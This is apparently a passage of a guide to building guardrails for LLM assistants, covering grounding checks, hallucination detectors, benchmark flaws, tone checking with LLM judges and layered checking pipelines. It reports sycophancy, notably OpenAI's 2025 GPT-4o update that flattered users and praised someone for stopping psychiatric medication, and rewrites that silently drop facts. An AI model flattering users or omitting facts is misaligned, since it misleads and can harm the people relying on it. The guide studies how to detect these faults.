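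People also find it hard to check answers against sources. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) built TRIVIA+, a set of 3,224 answers with sources of up to 94,000 characters. A single annotator was right only about 77% of the time after two rounds of training, so the researchers collected up to six labels for each sentence. None of the six detection methods they tested reached an overall F1 of 70. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with an ordinary prompt, scored 71.2 on sources under 1,000 characters and 62.1 on those over 5,000. That model dates from 2024, and newer ones may do better on long sources. GauntletScore's balanced accuracy fell only from 81.0 for sources under 200 words to 77.4 for those of 800 words or more.

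Chen and colleagues also found that artificial errors are much easier to detect than natural ones. They trained a detector that scored an F1 of 99.6 on HaluEval, a collection of errors a model made on request. The same method scored 66.3 on the natural errors in TRIVIA+. A hotel that tests its guardrail by planting mistakes in good answers is likely to overestimate how well it works.

In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) argue that a score always reflects both the detector and the benchmark. Besides the origin of the errors, they examine labels and granularity, the size of the unit that annotators mark. Many benchmarks have only two labels, so they count the hotel's contradicted charge and its unsupported refund time as the same kind of error. A high score on such a benchmark doesn't show that a checker could choose the right action for each.

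The size of the unit that annotators mark can change a score even more. In one of Belikova and Rykov's examples, the same prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether annotators marked characters, words, entities or sentences. Annotators also disagree about where an error begins and ends. In the hotel's reply, one person might mark "half" and another the whole phrase "half of the first night". For 154 answers that several people had marked, the researchers compared each person's marks with the majority view of the others. The average F1 was 0.29 when the marks had to match exactly and 0.65 when overlapping characters counted. Readers therefore can't tell which checker is better by comparing HaluGate's 59 with FaithLens's 86.4.

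### What a grounding check cannot see

A grounding check measures whether an answer agrees with the source, not whether it is true. If the hotel's page mistakenly lists the deadline as 6 p.m. when it is really noon, the checker will pass 6 p.m. and flag noon as a contradiction.

An outdated page causes the same problem and is probably more common, because old versions of a rule often stay online. The hotel can reduce the risk by removing expired pages from the search and giving the checker each page's date. The search can also return a current page about the wrong subject, such as the rules of another hotel in the same chain or, in the Munich case, a warning about another business. A checker therefore has to confirm both that the passage is about the right hotel or company and that its wording matches the answer.

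The opposite problem is a true claim that the source omits. Even if refunds do take five working days, AWS's check counts any information missing from the source as ungrounded, and LLM-AggreFact's labels follow the same convention. Flagging the claim therefore improves a checker's score on that benchmark, but the guest loses a correct and useful sentence. If the checker keeps rejecting the same true statement, the hotel's staff can add it to the website.

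A misleading selection of true claims is harder to fix. Suppose the page also rules out refunds for discounted bookings. A guest with a discounted booking asks about canceling, and the assistant replies that standard bookings are free to cancel until 6 p.m. two days before arrival. The page supports every word, and the reply is relevant to the question, so it would pass all three designs. But the guest may cancel and lose the money. To catch this, a checker would have to list the conditions on the page and test whether the reply includes those that apply to this guest. It would also need to know which kind of booking the guest has, which isn't on the page.

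## How are factual errors caught when there is no source to check against?

Suppose a guest asks the hotel's assistant when the cathedral across the square opened, and the assistant replies "1884". The hotel's website doesn't mention the cathedral, so a grounding check has nothing to compare the date with. A guardrail can still test whether the model was guessing, either by asking it again or by examining the numbers it computed while writing. The guardrail can also search the web for evidence.

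### Asking the question again

A model that doesn't know a date may give a different one each time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, call such wrong and arbitrary answers confabulations. They detect them by measuring how much a model's answers to one question vary in meaning:

1. The application asks the model the same question ten times, with enough randomness for the answers to differ.
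2. A language model compares the answers and groups those that entail each other, so "1884" and "It opened in 1884" go together.
3. The program computes the semantic entropy, which is higher when the answers are spread over more groups.

semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability of meaning c, and the sum covers all the meanings. The full version computes p(c) from the model's token probabilities. A simpler version, which works about as well, uses the share of samples in each group. If seven samples say 1884, two say 1894 and one says 1912, the result is:

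−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80 nats

If a model gave ten different dates for a cathedral's opening, the entropy would be 2.30 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Ten identical dates would give 0, even if they were all wrong.

Semantic entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the question as a whole, so the score would still be 0.80 if the assistant had told the guest 1894. SelfCheckGPT, an older method, measures the share of samples that contradict the answer the user would see. It would give 0.3 for 1884 and 0.8 for 1894, which is more useful for a guardrail that has to judge one reply.

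Researchers usually score these detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for ordinary entropy, which counts different wordings of the same answer as disagreement.

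The grouping step can go wrong. When some samples gave the exact date of a television service's launch and others gave only the year, the program treated them as different answers and wrongly reported a confabulation. Longer replies also take more computation to check, because the program has to split the reply into claims, write questions that each claim would answer, and sample three new answers to every question. A reply with ten claims would need at least 30 extra answers.

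Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong, for example because it learned a common misconception. This may happen often in models with alignment training. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, sampled ten answers to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a test that invites common misconceptions. For 40% of the questions, all ten answers had the same meaning. The formula gives each of those questions a score of 0, so the detector couldn't rank one above another and its AUROC on them was exactly 0.5.

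The problem varies widely between models. On a smaller set, Liu found that the aligned version of Qwen3-14B gave sampled answers that all had the same meaning for 28.5% of questions, compared with 1.0% for the version without alignment training. The figure was 5.5% for an aligned Llama model and 1.0% for an aligned Mistral model. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, reduced the problem only slightly.

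### Reading the model's probabilities and activations

A model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token and choosing one. If it gave 1884 a probability of 35% and 1894 a probability of 30%, it came close to giving the guest another date. The simplest detectors average these probabilities over the whole answer. But the average also includes uncertainty about wording, such as whether to begin with "The cathedral" or "It".

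*HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) uses the sequence of token probabilities instead of their average. For each token, the detector takes the probabilities of 20 candidates and five measures derived from them, such as how evenly the probability is spread over the alternatives. A small network learns which patterns tend to accompany errors. On a collection of ten kinds of task, the detector had an F1 of 67.0, averaged over right and wrong answers, compared with 43.0 for the best detector that used only averages.

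HALT needs a separate detector for each language model. When Shapiro and colleagues applied the detector for a Llama model to a Qwen model, the F1 score fell from 67.0 to 54.0, not much better than the 50.7 for weighted random guessing. Training a new detector takes minutes on a single graphics processor, but a developer would have to do it every time the model changed.

Other detectors use activations, the numbers that a model's layers compute as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier trained on the activations for answers that people or another model have labeled right or wrong. SAPLMA, a probe from 2023, uses only one layer's activations at the last token.

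*HALLUGUARD* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that needs no labeled errors. It computes a score from the structure of the model's internal representations and from how much small disturbances grow as the model writes. Its reported AUROC is up to 0.85 on RAGTruth, the collection of document-based answers from the previous section. For that figure, an answer counted as correct if its wording overlapped enough with a reference answer, which is a crude test of truth. When a language model judged correctness instead, the same detector scored 0.72.

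A company that rents its main model usually can't use probes or HalluGuard, because the provider doesn't expose the activations. It may be able to use HALT, since many providers return the probabilities of the top 20 tokens.

### Searching for evidence

A search-based checker tests a reply claim by claim, as many grounding checks do, but it has to find its own sources. FActScore and SAFE, two early systems, search separately for each claim. If the assistant also named the cathedral's architect and gave the height of its tower, SAFE would research the same building three times. In tests by Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (*EAVer*, 2026), SAFE averaged 107 searches per reply.

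Their own system, EAVer, averaged three. It lists the claims, rates its confidence in each and groups those about the same subject. If its confidence is high for every claim in a group, it judges them without searching. Otherwise it searches for evidence on the whole group, writes a short note on the results and uses the note to judge all the claims. One search could therefore be enough to check the cathedral's date, architect and height.

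Even with search, these systems accept many false or unsupported claims. On a human-labeled test, EAVer accepted 36% of the unsupported claims and SAFE accepted 66%. Claude Opus 4.8, a much larger model than EAVer's, accepted 42% without searching. EAVer's lead over Opus was larger on the other test, 42% to 69%, but EAVer's training data came from the same collection as that test.

EAVer's shortcut also has the same weakness as semantic entropy. If the model is confident that the cathedral opened in 1884, EAVer never runs the search that would correct the date. Finding the right page isn't always enough either, because *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) reports that accuracy also depends on how the evidence is arranged in the prompt.

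In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models write misleading news articles and then had an agent with web search check them. Checking an article this way cost 3 to 169 times as much as writing it.

The table compares the extra work for one short answer.

| Method | Access to the main model | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Answers only, in the simpler version | 10 more answers and up to 90 entailment checks |
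| SelfCheckGPT | Answers only | 10 to 20 more answers, each compared with the original |
| HALT | Probabilities of the top 20 tokens | No more answers, one run of a small network |
| SAPLMA | Activations | No more answers, about 0.1 seconds |
| EAVer | None | About 3 searches and a second model's verdicts |
| SAFE | None | About 107 searches, with model calls for each claim |

An application can generate the ten extra answers at the same time, so the guest might not wait much longer, but the hotel would still pay for all of them.

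### Why published results conflict

Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) argue in *PARALLAX* that much of the reported progress comes from badly built tests. They ran 22 detection methods on six datasets. In four of these, the prompt contained both a correct answer and an invented one, so a detector could succeed by picking up differences in wording. To measure this, they wrote a program that compares only the wording of the two answers, without access to the model, and it had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval. Their own probe, DRIFT, scored 0.96 there, but only 0.62 when the model wrote its answers freely.

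RAGTruth doesn't have this flaw, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that all 22 methods had AUROCs between 0.43 and 0.57 on it, no better than chance. However, their detailed results include one method at 0.78 and another at 0.39, which don't fit that summary. The test set was also small, with only 100 of their 500 answers. At that size, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is about 0.06, so a detector with a true AUROC of 0.6 could easily have scored 0.55.

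Other studies got better results on the same dataset, RAGTruth. HALT scored 0.71. In *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which compares 16 detectors on 17 datasets, SAPLMA scored between 0.70 and 0.78, depending on the model, compared with 0.46 in *PARALLAX*.

The most likely explanation is that the studies tested different answers. According to *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), six older models wrote RAGTruth's answers to questions, and their error rates ranged from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for a small Llama model. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used the human labels for the original answers, so their probes probably measured a newer model's activations as it read other models' text. Li and colleagues had each model write its own answers, which is closer to how a guardrail would work, but GPT-4o mini labeled them and may have made mistakes.

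This doesn't explain HALT's score, because Shapiro and colleagues also used the original answers. They had far more training data, about 60,000 labeled answers from several datasets. Their detector may also have learned to recognize the style of the weaker models, which would raise its score without helping it judge any one model's answers. They address part of this objection by testing HALT on text that a model wrote itself. HALT scored 0.90 to SelfCheckGPT's 0.65 on SQuAD, a reading test, but 0.65 to SelfCheckGPT's 0.91 on conversational questions.

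*PARALLAX* reports better results for probes on HaluBench, a set of questions from several fields. SAPLMA and DRIFT both scored 0.91, while SelfCheckGPT scored 0.54. Some of the probes' success may still come from wording, because the program that only compares texts scored 0.77. The probes also worked poorly on kinds of text they weren't trained on. In a separate test, a version of DRIFT trained on HaluBench scored 0.80 there and between 0.48 and 0.60 on the other five datasets. About 250 labeled answers trained a probe nearly as well as the full set, so a developer with access to activations could label some of its own assistant's answers instead of relying on a public dataset.

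### Results by task and model

OpenHalDet shows how much a detector's performance depends on the task. The table gives AUROC for six of its detectors, averaged over four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Stated confidence is the confidence the model reports when prompted for it. Perplexity averages the token probabilities, and MIND learns from activations without human labels.

| Detector | Questions | Answers from documents | Summaries | Math | Code |
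|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Perplexity | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| MIND | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| SAPLMA | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

The detectors that did best on most tasks read activations, but several others that read activations did worse than perplexity, which takes almost no extra computation. No detector did well on summaries, perhaps because a summary can contain one wrong detail among many right ones.

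Semantic entropy did much worse in Li and colleagues' tests than in Farquhar and colleagues' tests. Li and colleagues used five samples instead of ten, which gives a coarser score. They also used newer models, and if those models repeat their answers as often as Liu found, there was less disagreement between samples to measure.

The best detector can also change with the model. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (Mittal and Mittal, 2026) tested four detectors on two compressed models, each with 3 billion parameters and small enough to run on a laptop. Semantic entropy ranked last on the Llama model, with a score of 0.69, and first on the Qwen model, with 0.89. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.80, where −1 would be a complete reversal.

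This is weak evidence of a real reversal. Llama and Qwen answered so few of the 200 trivia questions correctly (12 and 5, respectively) that the detectors' margins of error overlapped for both models. With only four detectors, two random rankings would disagree at least this strongly one time in six. The audit's more useful result is that a simple count of the words the samples shared did about as well as the methods that compared meanings, at least on short trivia answers.

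OpenHalDet also shows, with more data, that a detector's performance can vary between models. A probe that predicts semantic entropy from activations scored 0.81 on questions with one Llama model and 0.65 with a Qwen model of the same size. A published ranking is therefore a poor guide to which detector will suit a particular assistant.

### Whether to search, warn or block

No detector of guessing is accurate enough to decide which ordinary answers to block. Suppose that one answer in ten is wrong and a detector has an AUROC of 0.79, the average for semantic entropy in the original study. If the scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 10% of the right answers will catch about 44% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the guardrail would block 44 wrong answers and 90 right ones. With an AUROC of 0.91, like the best probes on HaluBench,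 it would block 73 wrong answers and the same 90 right ones.

Some researchers are more optimistic. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* calls semantic entropy "readily usable as a safety gate" in clinical work. That is reasonable if the gate sends doubtful answers to a clinician, who can release the good ones. It would be dangerous if staff assumed every answer that passed was safe, because a model can repeat the same wrong dose ten times and still pass. Shapiro and colleagues describe HALT as an aid to human checking and warn against treating a low risk score as a guarantee.

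These scores are better used to trigger a search, since a false alarm then wastes a few cents or seconds instead of discarding a correct answer. If the hotel has no search tool, the assistant can tell the guest that it isn't sure of the date. Farquhar and colleagues suggest both uses, as well as declining to answer, which makes sense when a wrong answer would do more harm than no answer.

After a search, the application can correct or block a claim that a reliable page contradicts and add a warning if the search finds nothing, as it would after a grounding check. The application should always search for claims that could do serious harm, such as a medicine's dose or an accusation against a named person, because a model that is confidently wrong will not trigger a search.

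## How is tone checked?

Style guides often contain rules like "be friendly but professional", which neither a program nor a person can apply consistently. To check tone, a developer has to break it into narrower parts: banned and required words, reading level, formality, warmth, condescension, flattery, and anything else the style guide asks for. Each part can then have its own kind of checker.

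### Turning a vague rule into criteria

Suppose a guest who is due at the hotel on Friday writes on Thursday that their mother is in the hospital, and asks whether they still have to pay. The deadline for free cancellation has passed. The hotel would want this reply to pass its tone check:

"I'm sorry to hear about your mother. We have to charge you for one night because the free cancellation period ended on Wednesday. Shall I cancel the room now?"

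It would want this one to fail:

"No worries! As our terms clearly state, free cancellation ended on Wednesday, so you'll pay for one night. Great question, though!"

Both replies are factually correct, so both would pass a grounding check. The hotel could replace "be friendly but professional" with six criteria.

| Criterion | Checker | Fault in the second reply |
|---|---|---|
| No phrase from the banned list | Word list | "No worries!" |
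| No sentence over 25 words, and a reading ease score of at least 70 | Formula | None |
| No slang and no legal jargon | Small classifier | None |
| One sentence of sympathy if the guest mentions bad news | LLM judge that also reads the guest's message | Ignores the mother's illness |
| No hint that the guest should have known the answer | LLM judge | "As our terms clearly state" |
| No praise for the guest or the question | LLM judge | "Great question, though!" |

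Each criterion describes something a reviewer can find in the text. People may disagree about whether a reply sounds caring, but they can easily see whether it mentions the mother. The one-sentence limit also matters, because a judge that scores only sympathy might give a higher score to a whole paragraph of it.

### What fixed rules can measure

Word lists and formulas suit criteria that don't depend on meaning. Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) divided 21 writing rules on this basis in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*. Ordinary code checked 13, including rules on keywords, sentence length and reading level. GPT-4o mini judged the other eight, including whether a text kept to a given tone.

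Their measure of reading level was the Flesch reading ease score, which is higher for easier text:

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words)

The hotel's good reply has 29 words, 3 sentences and 41 syllables, which gives a score of about 77. The bad reply scores about 83, so it is even easier to read. The formula can detect a reply that is as hard to read as a contract, but not a rude one.

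Style rules can also conflict. If the hotel's style guide required "complimentary" instead of "free", the good reply's score would fall to 66 and the reply would fail. In nearly all of the seven models that Purpura and colleagues tested, answers that used the required keywords were less likely to reach the target reading level.

Formality is harder to measure with word lists. In *MATE*, Hong, Choi and colleagues (2025) used lists to score GPT-4o's side of Korean conversations and compared the scores with people's labels. The lists matched people almost perfectly on stock phrases that move a conversation along, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.99, but the kappa for formality was only 0.36, although people agreed with each other at 0.87. When people agree that well, a developer can collect consistent labels and train a small classifier on them.

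### How well do judges agree with people?

Warmth, condescension and flattery depend on meaning, so checking them usually takes an LLM judge. In Purpura and colleagues' test, the judge rated all seven models as keeping to the given tone in more than 99% of answers. That is suspiciously high, given how often the career-advice agent described earlier flattered people against its instructions. The judge scored each answer from 1 to 10, and half marks were enough to pass, so the test may have caught only the worst lapses. The judge's agreement with two human experts was 0.82 and 0.83, compared with 0.94 between the experts, but these figures cover all eight judged rules, not just tone.

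A judge can be reliable on one aspect of manner and unreliable on another. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), a study of how people informally test chatbots, judges and people agreed 88% of the time on whether tone and style fitted the user, with a kappa of 0.75. They agreed 48% of the time on how humanlike the answers were, with a kappa of 0.03, which is hardly better than chance.

Judges have particular trouble with indirect remarks. The judge in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) sorted remarks by how directly or politely the speaker put them. It matched the researchers' label on 91% of the 43 remarks they had agreed on. On 135 comments about other people's performances, such as recitals, it was right 70% of the time. It recognized all 31 blunt comments but only 1 of 14 indirect ones.

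This second test was hard for the judge because the labelers knew what each speaker privately thought. "It was interesting" is a veiled criticism if the speaker gave the recital 0 out of 3, but the words alone don't reveal that. Condescension is often indirect too. Many guests would read "As our terms clearly state" as an accusation of carelessness, even though it isn't explicitly one. A criterion that describes this pattern and gives examples is easier to apply than the question "Is this condescending?"

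Other research also suggests that narrow questions work better. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examined how models respond when a user disagrees with them. Two experts agreed almost perfectly on whether the model had explicitly apologized (a kappa of 0.91), but their overall kappa was 0.58. They also chose one of four labels for what the model did with its original claim. When they agreed on the label, the judge matched them only 45% of the time. When the researchers merged the labels into "kept" and "dropped", it matched them 85% of the time.

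An LLM judge can't be expected to match people closely when people often disagree with each other. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), people compared pairs of conversations and chose the one that would satisfy the user more, considering tone, helpfulness and clarity. They agreed with each other in 47% of cases and with two LLM judges in 59%. People called 22% of the comparisons a tie, while one judge did so in 7% and the other in less than 1%. So a developer who uses such a judge to compare two versions of an assistant may see a difference in tone that customers wouldn't notice.

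Some judges rate tone on a scale. *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (Nguyen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3 Flash to rate each paragraph of more than 600 workplace emails from 1 to 7 for empathy and formality. On the empathy scale, 1 meant cold, 4 neutral or mixed, and 7 warm and accommodating. The study then averaged the paragraph scores. Averaging suits a study of writing style, but a guardrail should act on the lowest score, because an email with four paragraphs that score 6 and one insulting paragraph that scores 1 still averages 5.

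There is little evidence that people would give the same ratings. Two people checked the ratings of only four emails, and the agreement figures in the paper's text differ from those in its table.

The choice of judge also affects the standard. When Nguyen and colleagues had several models rank the emails, weaker models ranked blunt emails above tactful ones, while stronger models did the reverse. In one task, where the writer had to refuse a new employee a private office, smaller models gave high ranks to emails that pointed out the employee's higher salary. The researchers considered this tactless, and larger models ranked those emails low. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the stronger models, scored the emails for tact, so the result may partly show that strong models judge emails similarly. Even so, a developer who switches to a cheaper judge could end up enforcing a different standard without changing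 the policy.

### Checking answers against a company's style guide

Adobe built an assistant for its annual conference, Adobe Summit, to answer attendees' questions about sessions, speakers and parking. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adobe Summit Concierge Evaluation with Human in the Loop*, describe how they checked whether the assistant's answers suited the brand. An LLM checker compares each answer with the event team's guidelines on tone, language and policy, and flags violations with an explanation. Human reviewers then make the final decision on each flagged answer. Human review works for testing and audits but is too slow for answering attendees live.

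Adobe's staff reviewed 624 interactions from internal testing before and during the event, and 188 needed some kind of fix. Only 5 of the 188 had the wrong tone, while 79 had errors in product knowledge. Questions about rooms and schedules give an assistant few chances to offend, so an assistant that handles complaints would probably do worse. Chen and colleagues don't report how often the checker missed faults or raised false alarms, so it may have missed some.

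A long style guide can make checking slow and expensive, because a judge may have to apply hundreds of rules to every text. *A Multi-Stage Workflow for the Review of Marketing Content* (Purpura, Chen and Shinde, 2026) describes a system for the bank Capital One that first selects the rules likely to be relevant. A small model ranks 460 rules by their similarity to a marketing email and keeps the top 50. This removes 89% of the checks and keeps about 89% of the relevant rules. A second model then judges the email against each remaining rule and explains any violation.

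Selecting rules by similarity makes sense when a rule concerns a subject, such as account fees. It could fail for tone, because a rule such as "never blame the customer" applies to every reply but may not resemble any of them. A developer who uses this method should skip the selection step for tone rules and check every reply against all of them.

### Do judges notice broken rules in long conversations?

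To test judges on whole customer-service conversations, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLIBENCH*, built a set of 318 simulated dialogues with planted violations. There are 111 about healthcare, 122 about insurance and 85 about airlines. On average, a dialogue has about 17 turns and nearly four violations. The researchers built them as follows:

1. They collected real companies' guidelines, removed identifying details and had a language model write more in the same style.
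2. A model altered some of the rules so that an agent following the new version would break the original. For instance, a rule to transfer a caller to a person immediately might become a rule to keep talking first.
3. They kept an altered rule only if one judge model confirmed that the agent's behavior had changed and a second judge model failed to notice the violation.
4. A simulated agent followed the altered guidelines while a simulated customer steered the conversation toward the altered rules.

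The researchers therefore knew which turns broke which rules. The judge under test received the original guidelines and the dialogue. For every turn by the agent, it had to name the rule that applied and decide whether the agent had broken it. The table shows the percentage of dialogues in which the judge got every turn right.

| Judge | Healthcare | Insurance | Airlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.1 | 51.3 | 49.1 |
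| GPT-5 | 28.4 | 30.0 | 47.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.4 | 28.8 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3, 8B, tuned for the task | 45.7 | 39.4 | 51.5 |

The measure is strict, since a judge that was right on 93% of turns, with independent errors, would get every turn of a 17-turn dialogue right only 29% of the time. GPT-5 caught between 78% and 84% of the violations, depending on the domain. The violations were also unusually hard to detect, because the third step had removed the ones that a judge model detected. Newer models may do better.

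Yang and colleagues tuned a small judge model on 1,400 airline examples with reasoning from GPT-5. It beat GPT-5 in all three domains, including the two it hadn't seen in training. But the training and test examples came from the same process, so its lead might shrink on real conversations.

When the researchers reviewed GPT-5's errors by hand, they found that it was too strict on compliant turns and too lax on violations, so a guardrail that used it as a judge would block some good replies and release some bad ones. On compliant turns, it sometimes required exact wording where a paraphrase was acceptable, or a order of steps that the guidelines didn't impose. On violations, it accepted actions that only resembled the right one, such as continuing the conversation instead of transferring the caller. It also overlooked missing steps, such as a request to upload a document.

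The evidence that GPT-5 was too lax is stronger than the evidence that it was too strict. In 57% of its errors on compliant turns, it chose the wrong rule, sometimes while correctly deciding that the agent had done nothing wrong, in which case a guardrail would not block the reply. It also chose the wrong rule in 70% of its errors on violations, and in each of those cases it missed the actual violation.

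CompliBench gives only indirect evidence about tone. The planted violations had to change what the agent did, not just its style, and the judge that confirmed each change ignored differences in tone. The guidelines include universal rules, such as always showing empathy, but the researchers never altered those. A judge could therefore do well on CompliBench and still approve a cold reply.

### Flattery and the GPT-4o update

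On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it flatter its users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Sycophancy means flattery and excessive agreement. Users reported that ChatGPT had congratulated a person who said they had stopped taking prescribed psychiatric medication. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of April 27 and began withdrawing the update the next day.

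A word list can't detect flattery, because whether praise is deserved depends on what is being praised. "That's a brave decision" may be a fair comment on a career change, but it is dangerous praise for someone who has stopped taking medication. A checker therefore needs enough knowledge to assess the decision itself, as well as the ability to recognize tone.

OpenAI's own tests missed the problem too. None of the evaluations it used to approve a launch tracked sycophancy. The automated evaluation results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was "slightly off", but OpenAI released it because of the users' positive response and later called that decision wrong.

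OpenAI suspects that users' ratings were also part of the cause. The update had added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which can favor agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. Customer ratings are therefore an unreliable test of whether an assistant flatters people, because customers may enjoy the flattery.

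OpenAI already had a written rule against sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, had a section on it. But a written rule has little effect on a launch if no test checks whether the model follows it. OpenAI has since said that it will treat personality problems as grounds for stopping a launch.

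A tester can check for flattery with a version of the swap test, submitting the same business plan once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, then comparing the praise. For single answers, a guardrail could apply narrower criteria, such as requiring any praise to name a specific strength and any reply about a risky plan to mention the main risk.

### When manner drifts over a long conversation

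A reply can pass every tone criterion and still not suit the conversation. Hong and colleagues had 29 people talk with GPT-4o in three stages of about 15 minutes each, exchanging answers to increasingly personal questions. Individual replies contained the usual signs of empathy, but participants often found them hollow because the model used similar phrases whatever they told it. When one participant described being depressed during the pandemic, GPT-4o began its reply with "You've had quite a range of experiences" and ended by suggesting the next question.

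*AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) found that people like AI's empathetic replies even though they follow a template. This seems to contradict the participants' complaints, but the paper examined single replies to Reddit posts. Both results make sense if a template works well once and becomes irritating when an assistant repeats it.

A checker that reads only the latest reply can't detect repetition across replies. A simple program could count how often the assistant has used the same opening, apology or expression of sympathy, and flag the third use. An LLM judge could also review the last ten turns at regular intervals, which would take less computation than rereading the whole conversation after every reply. These reviews would also help detect gradual changes in tone, such as when an assistant starts out formal and begins to copy an angry guest's language.

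### Rewriting the tone without changing the facts

If an answer is accurate but has the wrong tone, the application can have a model rewrite it instead of blocking it. But changing the tone can easily change the meaning.

Consider the assistant that told a customer the limit for returns was 30 days, as they would know if they had read the receipt. A safe rewrite is "The limit is 30 days, so I'm afraid five weeks is too late." A risky one is "We usually accept returns within 30 days, and we're always happy to help!" The word "usually" implies that the shop makes exceptions, and the offer of help suggests that this customer might get one. An application can guard against such changes in five steps:

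1. It gives the model the original reply and the specific fault, such as "blames the customer", with an instruction to change nothing else.
2. A program checks that the same numbers, dates and names appear in both versions.
3. An entailment model checks that the original supports every claim in the rewrite, so the rewrite adds nothing.
4. The entailment model then checks the reverse, so the rewrite leaves nothing out.
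5. The tone check runs again on the new version.

The third step should catch the word "usually", and the fourth should catch a rewrite that leaves out the deadline to avoid disappointing the customer. The fourth step should cover only the facts the customer needs, because the rewrite should drop some claims, such as the remark about the receipt.

Purpura, Chen and Shinde used a similar sequence to produce training data for their marketing system. A model removed a violation from an email while keeping the email's style, message and length, and a further check confirmed the violation was gone. A tone rewrite instead has to change the style and keep the content.

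Language models made people's drafts of workplace emails warmer and more formal, and the rewritten emails usually did better with LLM judges. But a rewrite can also remove information. In one draft, the writer told an employee with a new baby that the company was very rigid and made no exceptions to its office policy. Claude 3.5 Haiku's version opened with congratulations on the baby and an invitation to discuss "upcoming workplace changes". This opening is much kinder, but it leaves out that the policy has no exceptions.

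Models also tend to rewrite everything in the same voice. When Nguyen and colleagues prompted a Qwen model to make emails cold and informal, it failed until they gave it examples written by people. A games shop that wants a dry, casual assistant would probably need to put sample replies in the rewriting prompt.

Fixing one fault of tone can cause another. In a second study with 53 people, Hong and colleagues had GPT-4o criticize and rewrite each reply before the participant saw it. The instructions asked for natural language and warned against indiscriminate agreement. The replies sounded more natural, but expressions of agreement increased from the first study, by 98% when the model's persona resembled the participant's and by 25% when it was the opposite. The two studies involved different people, so the rewriting may not explain the whole increase. But the result is a good reason to check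 the rewritten reply against every tone criterion, including those the original passed.

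## How are the checks combined, and what happens when one fires?

No single check covers all four faults, so developers put several between the model and the user. Suppose the shop gives its assistant the five checks below. The times are invented but plausible.

| Check | What it looks for | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | Swearing and competitors' names | 1 ms |
| Toxicity classifier | Insults, threats and hate | 30 ms |
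| Stereotype classifier | Biased statements about groups | 100 ms |
| Tone classifier | Blame, flattery and coldness | 30 ms |
| Grounding verifier | Claims that the shop's pages contradict or don't support | 150 ms |

Each classifier gives a score from 0 to 1. The application passes a reply that scores below 0.3 and flags one that scores above 0.8. It sends anything in between to an LLM judge, which takes about 2 seconds.

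### One faulty reply, from draft to screen

A customer asks whether five weeks is too late to return a kettle. The model drafts this reply: "You have 60 days, as anyone could see from the receipt, so you can still return it."

1. The word list finds nothing, and the other four checks start at the same time.
2. The toxicity and stereotype classifiers pass the draft. The grounding verifier flags "60 days", because the returns page allows 30.
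3. The tone classifier gives the draft 0.6, so the application sends it to the judge. The judge decides that "as anyone could see from the receipt" blames the customer.
4. The application sends the model the draft, the returns page and a description of both faults. The model writes: "I'm sorry, but our limit is 30 days, so five weeks is too late. We can offer you store credit instead."
5. The checks run again. The number and the tone are now right, but the page doesn't mention store credit, so the grounding verifier flags that sentence.
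6. The model tries again without the offer. The new reply passes every check, and the customer sees it.

If each rewrite takes 0.9 seconds, the customer waits about 4 seconds longer than for an unchecked reply. A good draft with no doubtful scores would add only about 0.15 seconds to the wait.

### In sequence or in parallel?

The five checks would take 311 milliseconds if they ran one after another, but in parallel the customer waits only 150 milliseconds, the time the slowest check takes. Traefik's tool for running checks in parallel cancels the remaining checks as soon as one blocks the text or fails, according to its documentation, *Parallel LLM Guard*.

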